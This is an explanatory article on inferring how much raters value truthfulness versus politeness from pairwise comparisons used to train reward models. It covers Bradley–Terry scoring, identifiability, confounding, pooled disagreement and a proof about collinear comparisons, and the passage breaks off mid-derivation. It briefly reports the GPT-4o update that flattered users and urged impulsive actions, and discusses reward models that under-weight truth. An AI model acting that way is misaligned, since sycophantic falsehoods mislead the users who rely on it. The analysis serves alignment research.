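# Learning how much people value truthfulness and politeness when comparisons mix the two

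## How choices between two answers become weights on qualities

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human choices. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which makes one comparison. The developer collects thousands of comparisons and adjusts the chatbot to write more answers like the winners. But the two answers differ in several qualities at once. A quality, or desideratum, is anything people want in an answer, such as truthfulness or politeness. The record shows only which answer won, so a developer who wants to know how much raters care about each quality has to infer it.

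Comparisons became the usual training data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can also tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and were asked which clip was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

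Comparing written answers is slower and more expensive. Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect comparisons costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Each choice also shows only which of the two answers was judged better, and both may be wrong.

### The reward model

No set of comparisons covers every answer a chatbot might write, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer.

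InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that the team used to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word.

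Reinforcement learning came last. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm nudges the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the standard form, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, sets out, the algorithm maximises

average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The second term is a penalty that keeps the chatbot's text close to what it wrote before this training. The developer sets the penalty's strength, β. No rater looks at the answers during this step, so any errors in the reward model directly affect the chatbot's behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) adds that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good.

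The score is a single number, but it has to combine many qualities. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists some of them: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste. Raters often mark how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but most developers keep only which answer won. So every reward model strikes some balance between the qualities, even if nobody chose it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues deliberately prioritized helpfulness in the training data, then asked the raters in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were the qualities the team really cared about.

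### From scores to choices

Fitting scores to picks requires an assumption about how scores produce picks, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. A player three times as strong as the opponent wins three games in four.

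Scores are the logarithms of strengths. In terms of scores the rule becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and 3 into 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings likewise predicts who will win.

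Training the reward model means finding the parameters that make the observed picks most probable. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and changes the parameters to lower it. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05 and the parameters change little. The loss rises to about 3.05 if the chosen answer scores 3 points below, and the correction is large.

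Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why the Bradley–Terry rule, which is used to rank players, should suit chatbot answers, when most answers are compared with few others or none. Part of the reply is that a reward model computes each answer's score from features of the text, so a choice between two answers also affects the scores of other answers that share those features. The rule also forces all answers into a single order, so, as Fang and colleagues note, it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Lambert calls it a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. These criticisms do not explain the problem with truthfulness and politeness, which arises even when raters follow the rule exactly.

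### A score made of two qualities

A reward model is a large neural network, and nobody can open it and read off a figure for politeness. To reason about how much each quality counts, it helps to write the score in the simplest form that has such figures in it:

r = w_t·t + w_p·p

Here t is how truthful an answer is, and p is how polite it is. The weights w_t and w_p are how much one unit of each quality adds to the score.

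Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit scores of this form in *The Missing Coefficients*, using 29 qualities for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories. They estimated each simulated user's weights from 100 comparisons and built a model to match them. Counting only clear verdicts, the simulated users preferred these models to one with equal weights 92% of the time for summaries, 77% for captions and 64% for stories. So a weighted sum can capture something useful, at least about simulated users. But it assumes that a unit of politeness is worth the same in a true answer as in a false one. It can't represent a rater who values politeness in true answers but finds a polite lie worse than a rude one.

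Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, and the plan is weak. Four answers are possible, with t and p each either 0 or 1:

- a polite truth, (1, 1), which explains kindly that the plan will lose money
- a blunt truth, (1, 0), which calls the plan hopeless
- a polite falsehood, (0, 1), which praises the plan warmly
- a rude falsehood, (0, 0), which tells the user that the plan is obviously fine and the question a waste of time

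For a rater with w_t = 2 and w_p = 1, a polite truth scores 3, an impolite truth 2, a polite falsehood 1 and an impolite falsehood 0.

The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the gap between two scores, and with a linear score the gap is

r_A − r_B = w_t·(t_A − t_B) + w_p·(p_A − p_B)

The two brackets make up the difference vector, which lists how much the answers differ in each quality. The six possible comparisons give the following results for this rater.

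| First answer | Second answer | Difference vector (t, p) | Score gap | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite truth | Rude falsehood | (1, 1) | 3 | 95% |
| Polite truth | Polite falsehood | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| Blunt truth | Rude falsehood | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| Polite truth | Blunt truth | (0, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| Polite falsehood | Rude falsehood | (0, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| Blunt truth | Polite falsehood | (1, −1) | 1 | 73% |

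Points that both answers earn equally cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The polite truth and the blunt truth both get 2 points for truthfulness, so comparing them can help a developer estimate w_p but not w_t, however many raters repeat the comparison. The same applies to qualities outside the formula. If both answers are equally long, the choice between them doesn't show how much raters like length.

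The last three rows have the same probability for different reasons. In the first two, the answers are equally truthful, so the rater picks the more polite one 73% of the time. In the last, truthfulness adds 2 to the gap and lower politeness subtracts 1. A developer who saw only the 73% and not the difference vector could not tell these cases apart.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would be enough to recover it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as unidentifiable if two different settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. Two features of the score cannot be identified even when the data include every possible pair of answers.

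One is the overall level of the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores in the business-plan example leaves every gap, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the developer could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the probabilities. So the comparisons don't determine whether the best answer about the business plan is better or worse than the best answer about a holiday. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, makes the related point that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar comparisons in the training data connect. The unknown level does no harm in training a chatbot, because the chatbot only chooses among answers to the current prompt. Developers set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that example answers written by their contractors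 averaged zero.

The other is the size of the weights, which no one can separate from the rater's noise. Noise here means one person's inconsistency, not disagreement between people. It enters the rule as a number τ, the temperature, that divides the score gap:

P(A beats B) = σ((w_t·Δt + w_p·Δp) / τ)

with Δt and Δp for the two entries of the difference vector. A rater with weights (2, 1) and τ = 1 behaves exactly like a rater with weights (4, 2) and τ = 2. The second cares twice as much and is twice as erratic, and no comparison will ever distinguish them. Or take the first rater at the end of a long shift, with the same values but τ = 2. The polite truth now beats the blunt truth only 62% of the time, and a developer who assumed τ = 1 would conclude that the weights had halved.

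Researchers again fix the scale by convention. Shen and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, so (2, 1) becomes (2/3, 1/3) and the temperature τ accounts for the difference in scale. Knox and colleagues mostly leave the temperature out, because rescaling the scores has the same effect. However, a change of scale cannot reproduce every kind of noise, such as mistakes made at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better.

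### The exchange rate

Dividing one weight by the other cancels the scale. The ratio w_t / w_p is the number of units of politeness that make up for the loss of one unit of truthfulness. For the rater in the table, this ratio is 2, and it is still 2 at the end of the long shift.

The exchange rate is also the part that matters for the chatbot's behavior. Doubling both weights doesn't change the order of the answers. It makes the score count for more against the penalty in reinforcement learning, but a developer can cancel that effect exactly by doubling β. Changing β can't turn an exchange rate of one half into 2.

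In the business-plan example, as long as both weights are positive, the polite truth comes first and the rude falsehood last. The exchange rate decides only the order of the other two answers, and the blunt truth beats the polite falsehood only if the rate is above 1. This matters even though the chatbot can aim for the polite truth, because softening bad news often blurs it, and most real answers lie between the four corners. Suppose one answer hedges its verdict to stay pleasant, at (0.6, 1), and another is clear and somewhat brisk, at (1, 0.5). With weights (2, 1), the clear answer wins by 2.5 to 2.2. With the weights swapped, the hedged answer wins by 2.6 to 2.0, and training would push the chatbot towards hedging.

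OpenAI met a failure of this sort with an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it trains on. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, and the episode does not measure how much truthfulness anyone would trade for pleasantness. But it resembles what a reward model would produce if it gave truthfulness too little weight relative to pleasantness.

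Whether a developer can tell from the comparisons how much raters value truthfulness relative to politeness depends on which pairs the raters saw. If they mostly saw polite truths paired with rude falsehoods, they will have picked the polite truth in about 95% of those pairs. That figure depends only on the sum of the two weights, so their choices do not show which quality they rewarded.

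## What confounding is, and how it differs from conflict and disagreement

Comparing only polite truths with rude falsehoods creates a problem that statisticians call confounding. Several other problems with comparisons look similar but need different remedies. Telling them apart requires more precise definitions of truthfulness and politeness.

### Truthfulness, honesty and politeness

An answer is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if the speaker believes what it states. It is polite if it shows care for the listener's standing and feelings.

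| What the speaker says | Truthful | Honest | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lie: "I love the scarf", from someone who dislikes it | No | No | Yes |
| Tactful correction: "It's actually Canberra, though lots of people guess Sydney" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rude truth: "It's Canberra, as any child knows" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sincere mistake: "I think you'll find it's Sydney" | No | Yes | Yes |

Truthfulness and honesty differ only when a speaker is sincerely mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models. It asks a model a question neutrally, to find out what the model believes, and then again under pressure to deceive. Comparing the answer given under pressure with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a speaker who is unsure of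 a quantity could report a belief, a set of probabilities or an average, and that each kind of report needs its own definition of honesty.

A rater can check whether a chatbot named the right capital of Australia, but not whether it believed its answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no working definition where researchers can't tell what a system takes to be true. A comparison between two answers is therefore evidence of how much raters value truthfulness, and only indirect evidence of how much they value honesty. Some sources use these terms differently. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses "truthful" to mean asserting only what one believes, which is honesty in the sense above. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls falsehoods "lies" if they are actively selected for, a definition that doesn't require access to a system's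 beliefs. Training against a reward model that gives truthfulness too little weight could produce such lies.

### When two qualities are confounded

In an experiment, two factors are confounded if they vary together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. Suppose a gardener fertilises only the tomato plants on the sunny side of the house. Those plants do better, but the gardener can't tell whether the sun or the fertiliser was responsible. This is full confounding, because no plant got one without the other. If the gardener had also fertilised a few plants in the shade, the confounding would be partial, and those few plants would provide much of the information about which factor mattered.

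The entries of the difference vector have to vary separately across comparisons, and varied answers alone don't ensure this. A developer could have equal numbers of all four kinds of answer about the business plan and still collect fully confounded data, by pairing every polite truth with a rude falsehood and every other answer with one of its own kind. Confounding is therefore a property of a set of comparisons, and the same two qualities can be fully confounded in one dataset and cleanly separated in another, even with the same raters.

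**Conflict** depends on which answers a writer can produce. Truthfulness and politeness conflict if a writer can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. In the business-plan example they hardly conflict, because a writer can tell the truth politely. But they are still fully confounded if raters only compare answers that are polite and true with answers that are rude and false.

Conflict can also cause confounding. If every more candid answer is also harsher, every pair is an opposed pair, and the choices reveal only the difference between the two weights. Raters with weights (2, 1) and (10, 9) both pick the blunt truth over the polite falsehood 73% of the time, although their exchange rates are 2 and about 1.1. But a developer whose data consist mostly of polite truths and rude falsehoods needs some opposed pairs.

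**A spurious cue** is a feature that affects choices, or goes along with features that do, but deserves no weight. Length is the usual example. If raters tend to pick longer answers because those answers contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward padding. A developer who knows that length deserves no weight can set its weight to zero. But truthfulness and politeness both deserve some weight, so the developer has to find out how much each deserves.

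Methods for removing spurious cues can also remove a value we want to measure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe earlier work that treats a feature of an answer as spurious if it doesn't depend on the prompt. That rule covers length and formatting, but it would probably cover much of politeness too, because a reader can usually tell that an answer is courteous without seeing the question.

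**Disagreement** means that raters hold different weights. Suppose half the raters have weights of (3, 0) for truthfulness and politeness, and the other half have (0, 3). Both groups pick a polite truth over a rude falsehood 95% of the time, so fully confounded data hide the disagreement. Less confounded pairs can reveal it, but a developer who doesn't know who made each choice can misread the results. When a blunt truth is paired with a polite falsehood, the groups choose the truth 95% and 5% of the time. The average is 50%, the same as for one rater who values the two qualities equally. When pairs differ only in truthfulness, raters choose the truth 73% of the time on average, which implies a weight of about 1. By symmetry, pairs that differ only in politeness imply the same weight for politeness. But the 95% rate for polite truths over rude falsehoods implies that the weights add up to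 3, so no single pair of weights fits all these choices.

**A common cause** exists when the type of user affects both the prompt and the preference. Suppose doctors mostly ask a chatbot about drug doses and care a lot about accuracy, while amateur poets mostly ask what it thinks of their poems and care a lot about tact. The developer sees that truthfulness wins on medical prompts. This could be because medical questions make people value truthfulness more, or because the people who ask them already do. More varied pairs of answers wouldn't show which explanation is right. The developer would have to show the doctors' prompts to the poets. Researchers in causal inference generally use "confounding" to mean this problem in particular.

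### Comparisons as an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a comparison like a clinical trial. The prompt and its two answers are the treatment, and the rater's pick is the outcome. A given rater would make some pick for every prompt and pair of answers, but the data contain only the picks for pairs that the rater saw, so a reward model has to predict the others.

They show that the observed choices are enough for this under three assumptions. First, the recorded pick must be the one the rater would make on seeing that pair. Second, the pair a rater sees must be unrelated to how that rater would choose, which fails when users write their own prompts. Third, every prompt and pair of answers must have had some chance of appearing. Taken literally, this third assumption fails for text, since most possible answers never appear in any dataset.

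To get around this, they assume that a short list of underlying qualities captures everything about a text that affects its score. Some of these qualities belong to the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Others belong to the answer, such as its factual correctness. The last assumption then has to hold only for the qualities:

0 < P(prompt type = x, qualities of A = z, qualities of B = z′) < 1

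for every x, z and z′. If it holds, a developer can predict choices between answers that nobody has seen from choices between answers with the same qualities. This is the overlap condition. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call it latent positivity, and keep "overlap" for the stricter version in which every combination must appear within each kind of user.)

For the four kinds of answer about the business plan, overlap means that all 16 ordered pairings can occur for every type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Estimating the weights in a weighted sum requires much less than full overlap, because two kinds of pair are enough if their difference vectors don't lie on one line. Full overlap would also reveal raters whose preferences no weighted sum fits, such as those who find a polite lie worse than a rude one.

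Overlap often fails for ordinary reasons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. A complete answer usually needs some length, so few answers are both complete and brief. No method can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated qualities, and separating the effects of strongly correlated ones is possible but takes a lot of data.

They tested the second case on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer from 0 to 5 on several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed the "rater's" choices by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following 3/4. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each, in which the differences in the two qualities had correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and trained reward models on the texts and choices, without the quality scores. They then tested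 each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on opposed pairs, where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The correlation lowers the score by less than two points on similar pairs and by almost seven on opposed pairs, so a developer who tested only on similar pairs would barely notice it. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would face with the real dataset.

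The likely reason is that opposed pairs become scarce. If the differences in the two qualities follow a normal distribution, the share of opposed pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This share is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. In the other pairs, one answer is better in both qualities, so any positive weights predict the same winner.

The gap between the columns overstates the effect of confounding. Opposed pairs were harder even at zero correlation, presumably because the two differences partly cancel and leave the scores closer together. The models also got only 69% right on similar pairs, although the choices contained no noise apart from ties, so their errors evidently came from recognising the qualities in the text as well as from weighing them.

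### When users' objectives shape their prompts

The paper's other experiment concerns the common cause. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some comparisons by which answer was more helpful and others by which was more harmless. The two parts contain very different prompts, since people testing for harmlessness try to provoke bad behaviour. An augmented version adds a synthetic label to each comparison for the other objective. This let the researchers vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

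They trained three designs of reward model on 30,000 comparisons each, and gave every model the objective that applied. The base design took the objective as an extra input. The multihead design computed a shared representation of the text and then used a separate output for each objective. The adversarial design added a second network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, and training penalised the representation when those predictions were accurate. The table gives their accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness.

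| Objective matches prompt type | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Better designs helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched pairs, but did slightly worse than the base design when it contained none. On matched pairs, the adversarial model trained without any mismatched pairs scored 68.4%, against 64.1% for the base model. So a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have picked the design that did worst on mismatched pairs.

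The models were also given users' objectives, which a real developer would lack because users rarely state them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices. They also argue for generating pairs of answers that differ in only one quality, instead of relying on whatever pairs turn up.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Most developers train one reward model on the choices of many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which objective the rater had in mind. They proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count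 is the average probability that it beats another answer, taken over all the raters and all the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of raters have weights (1, 2) for truthfulness and politeness, the other 40% have weights (6, 1), and everyone always picks the answer they score higher.

| Answer | Score from the 60% | Score from the 40% | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite truth | 3 | 7 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
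| Blunt truth | 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.47 |
| Polite falsehood | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Rude falsehood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blunt truth has a far higher average score than the polite falsehood but a slightly lower Borda count, because the comparisons record that a minority preferred the blunt truth but not how strongly. The reward model would therefore rank the polite falsehood first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and would rather read something else.

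Whether the average score is the better standard is debatable. Using it assumes that a point means the same to both groups, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also proved that no method can recover the ranking by average score in every case, even from unlimited pooled comparisons. A method can recover it if raters' departures from the average are independent from answer to answer and equally spread. Disagreement about truthfulness isn't independent in this way, because a rater who cares more about truth than the average rater will score all the true answers higher.

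The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 40% in the table pretended to rank the polite falsehood below the rude one, the polite falsehood's Borda count would fall to 0.40, and the blunt truth would overtake it.

None of this depends on confounding. The Borda result assumes that raters compare every pair of answers, so there is no lack of overlap. The remedy is to find out the hidden context, or at least to detect that it exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. In one version, the share was 89% for the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons, but 53% for the two combined. The method could therefore detect that context was missing without being given information about what it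 was.

### Two answers or three

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proved another limit on learning from pairwise choices, which is easy to confuse with the problem of recovering weights. They describe a population of users by the average score of each answer and the correlations between scores, which measure whether people who especially like one answer also tend to like another. If scores follow a normal distribution across the population, then for any three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations predict exactly the same results for every pairwise comparison.

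Suppose two blunt truths with slightly different wording and a polite falsehood are all equally popular on average. When people compare two answers at a time, each answer wins half the time, however tastes for the answers are correlated. When people pick the best of all three, each answer wins a third of the time if tastes for them are unrelated and equally varied. But if people who like one blunt truth almost always like the other about as much, the polite falsehood wins about half the time and the blunt truths split the rest.

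Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices are enough to recover both the averages and the correlations, apart from a shift and rescaling of the scores. The number of choices their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, and they showed that no method can make it grow much more slowly.

The gain depends on how much people's tastes vary around the averages. On simulated data with equal averages and strong correlations, the researchers trained models to predict which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. A model trained on best-of-three choices was 79% accurate, while the same kind of model trained on pairs was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. In a survey where every person ranked every kind of sushi, the figures were 68% and 65%, and a plain Bradley–Terry model reached 66%. For jokes and films,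 training on best-of-three choices beat training on pairs by one to five percentage points but did no better than plain Bradley–Terry.

Pairwise comparisons can reveal how much one person values truthfulness relative to politeness, if the pairs are varied enough. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how tastes vary across a population. Having raters choose the best of three answers doesn't remove confounding either. Suppose a rater sees a rude falsehood, a half-true and fairly polite answer, and a polite truth, at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). All three scores depend only on the sum of the weights, so the choice reveals nothing about their ratio. The theorem also applies to choices that the developer has pooled, but if one rater compares all three pairs and the developer keeps those choices together, they amount to a ranking of three.

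### Whether an exchange rate exists at all

So far the problem has been to find how much politeness people would give up for a given gain in truthfulness. Some people would object that no such amount exists.

One version of the objection is that truthfulness is a constraint, so no amount of politeness makes up for a lie. AI companies have written similar rules. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids even white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them. The chatbot should offer sympathy and say that it can't predict her reaction, rather than promise forgiveness. Anthropic rules out telling someone that you love a gift you dislike. It does not class honesty as a hard constraint, meaning a limit on Claude's actions that nothing can outweigh, but wants it to work as "something quite similar to one".

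A weighted sum can produce the same rankings as a constraint if the qualities are bounded. If truthfulness varies in steps of a tenth and politeness runs from 0 to 1, any exchange rate above 10 units of politeness per unit of truthfulness does this for every pair. Raters should still behave differently under the two views. With a true exchange rate, they should choose the falsehood more often as it gets smaller and the gain in politeness gets larger. With a constraint, they should choose it only by mistake. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, that should happen about 5% of the time, however polite the falsehood is.

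To tell the views apart, a developer needs opposed pairs with differences of many sizes, including pairs where a small falsehood makes a response much kinder. Even then, a finite set of comparisons can't prove that truthfulness is a constraint, though it can show that the exchange rate is above some figure.

A developer can also impose the constraint as a policy, whatever raters prefer. The developer then doesn't need a weight on truthfulness, but does need a reliable way to detect falsehoods, and needs comparisons between equally truthful answers to learn about politeness. The constraint doesn't settle how much information to volunteer. Anthropic distinguishes a strong duty not to deceive from a weak duty to volunteer information, which other considerations can outweigh. If a user's pet has died of a preventable illness and the user asks whether they could have done something differently,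 Anthropic doesn't want Claude simply to reply that nothing could have been done. Claude could instead say that hindsight creates a clarity that wasn't there at the time. How much painful detail to include is still a trade-off between candour and kindness, and a developer could learn from raters how to make it.

The other version of the objection is that people do trade truthfulness against politeness, but not at a fixed rate. They want different things from a doctor and from a dinner guest. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, cite research in which honest feedback at work improves relationships and helps the recipient grow. But they also say that telling someone their cooking is bad can do needless harm, and that a white lie may help preserve the relationship. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly note that the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary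 than for a story. They argue that the type of prompt rarely just adds a constant to the score.

The natural reply is to let the weights depend on the context. Suppose they are (3, 1) for medical questions and (1, 2) for poems. The exchange rates are then 3 and 1/2, and a single estimate from pooled data would fall between them, depending on how many prompts of each kind the dataset contained. Estimating the weights separately for each context avoids this, but the developer then needs well-separated pairs within each context. Opposed pairs about medicine can't make up for missing ones about poetry unless the developer assumes some connection between the two sets of weights. If every prompt had its own weights, nothing learned from one prompt would apply to the next.

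Some apparent changes in the weights are actually changes in what counts as a falsehood. OpenAI allows its models to make up government statistics for a satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true. If a developer scored such an answer as untruthful, they would wrongly conclude that a rater who chose it for its funnier statistic cared less about truthfulness. Developers therefore have to account for context when they measure truthfulness, before they estimate any weights.

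People can choose between a blunt truth and a polite falsehood without having a common scale for truth and politeness in their heads. The weights need only summarise those choices, so they don't depend on "two units of politeness for one of truth" meaning anything to the people choosing, or on the two qualities sharing a scale at all. A developer can test whether any weights summarise the choices by estimating them from some kinds of pair, such as pairs that differ in one quality, and checking whether they predict the choices between opposed pairs.

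## Why comparisons along a single line cannot reveal the weights

A developer can check weights against opposed pairs only if the data contain some. Suppose instead that in every pair the more truthful answer is also more polite, and the difference in politeness is always half the difference in truthfulness. The developer could not then learn the exchange rate between truthfulness and politeness, however many such comparisons they collected.

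### The proof

Let d be the direction in which all the pairs differ, here (1, 0.5). Every difference vector is then s·d, where s is the size of the step. For example, comparing (1, 0.5) with (0, 0) gives s = 1, and comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.2, 0.6) gives s = 0.4. The answers themselves can be scattered widely, as long as their differences are all multiples of d.

For a pair with step s, the score gap is

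r_A − r_B = w_t·s + w_p·0.5s = s·(w_t + 0.5·w_p)

The bracket is the dot product w·d, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of d. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater picks A with probability σ(s·(w·d)).

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that those weights give to the whole record of choices. If the choices are independent, it is a product with one factor per comparison:

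L(w) = σ(s₁·(w·d)) × σ(s₂·(w·d)) × σ(s₃·(w·d)) × …

Here each s is the step from the rejected answer to the chosen one, so it is negative when the rater picked the less truthful answer. The weights appear in this formula only through w·d, so two sets of weights with the same w·d give the same probability to every possible record of choices, however long. Training a reward model means maximising this likelihood, so the choices cannot be used to tell the two sets apart.

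More data lets us estimate w·d precisely. If the more truthful answer wins 88% of the pairs with s = 1, then w·d = 2, because σ(2) is 88%. But this gives only one equation, w_t + 0.5·w_p = 2, for two unknowns. Here are three of its solutions, with what each implies for an opposed pair.

| Weights (w_t, w_p) | w·d | More truthful answer wins when s = 1 | Blunt truth scores | Polite falsehood scores | Blunt truth beats polite falsehood |
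|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 88% | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 88% | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| (0, 4) | 2 | 88% | 0 | 4 | 2% |

A rater with weights (2, 0) cares only about truthfulness and a rater with weights (0, 4) cares only about politeness, but they behave identically on these pairs. Moving down the table one row adds (−1, 2) to the weights, which takes away one point per unit of truthfulness and adds two per unit of politeness. Politeness always changes by half as much as truthfulness, so the two effects cancel in every pair. Even if we assume that neither weight is negative, the exchange rate can still be anything from zero to infinity.

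Suppose the developer fixes the scale of the weights by requiring them to add up to 1. The estimate of how much raters value truthfulness then depends on the value the developer assumes for the temperature τ, the rater's level of noise. The data fix (w·d)/τ at 2, so each assumed τ gives only one solution, which can make the problem look solved. The solution is (1, 0) with τ = 1/2, (1/3, 2/3) with τ = 1/3, and (0, 1) with τ = 1/4. These are the three rows of the table, rescaled.

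The same argument works for any number of qualities. Shen and colleagues show that two sets of weights predict the same choices if and only if the difference between them has a dot product of zero with every difference vector in the data. Recovering the weights on 29 qualities, as in their radiology summaries, therefore requires pairs that differ in 29 independent directions, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

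Theoretical work on reward models often excludes this case by assumption. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes that the average outer product of the difference vector with itself is positive definite, so the pairs must vary at least somewhat in every direction. For d = (1, 0.5) and s = 1, this matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). Its determinant is 0, so it isn't positive definite, and guarantees that rest on the assumption don't apply.

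### Pairs that only trade one quality for the other

Suppose every pair is an opposed pair, with d = (1, −1). Then w·d = w_t − w_p, so raters with weights (2, 1) and (10, 9) make the same choices on such pairs.

These data are still more useful than pairs in which both qualities rise together. If both weights are positive, a positive difference means the exchange rate is above 1, which determines the order of the four answers about the business plan.

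Comparisons along a single line don't settle the order of answers in between. With weights (2, 1), the clear, brisk verdict at (1, 0.5) beats the hedged one at (0.6, 1), but with weights (10, 9), the hedged verdict scores higher, 15 to 14.5. The developer also can't predict how often raters would choose a polite truth over a blunt one. They would do so 73% of the time with the smaller weights and almost always with the larger ones.

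### How training settles the weights by accident

A training run always ends with some particular weights, so something other than the choices has to settle which. Often it is a penalty on large weights, which developers add to keep the fit stable. The most common kind, called ridge, adds a small multiple of w_t² + w_p² to the loss. Among all the weights with w·d = 2, the sum of squares is smallest at

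w = 2·d / (d·d) = 2·(1, 0.5) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0.8)

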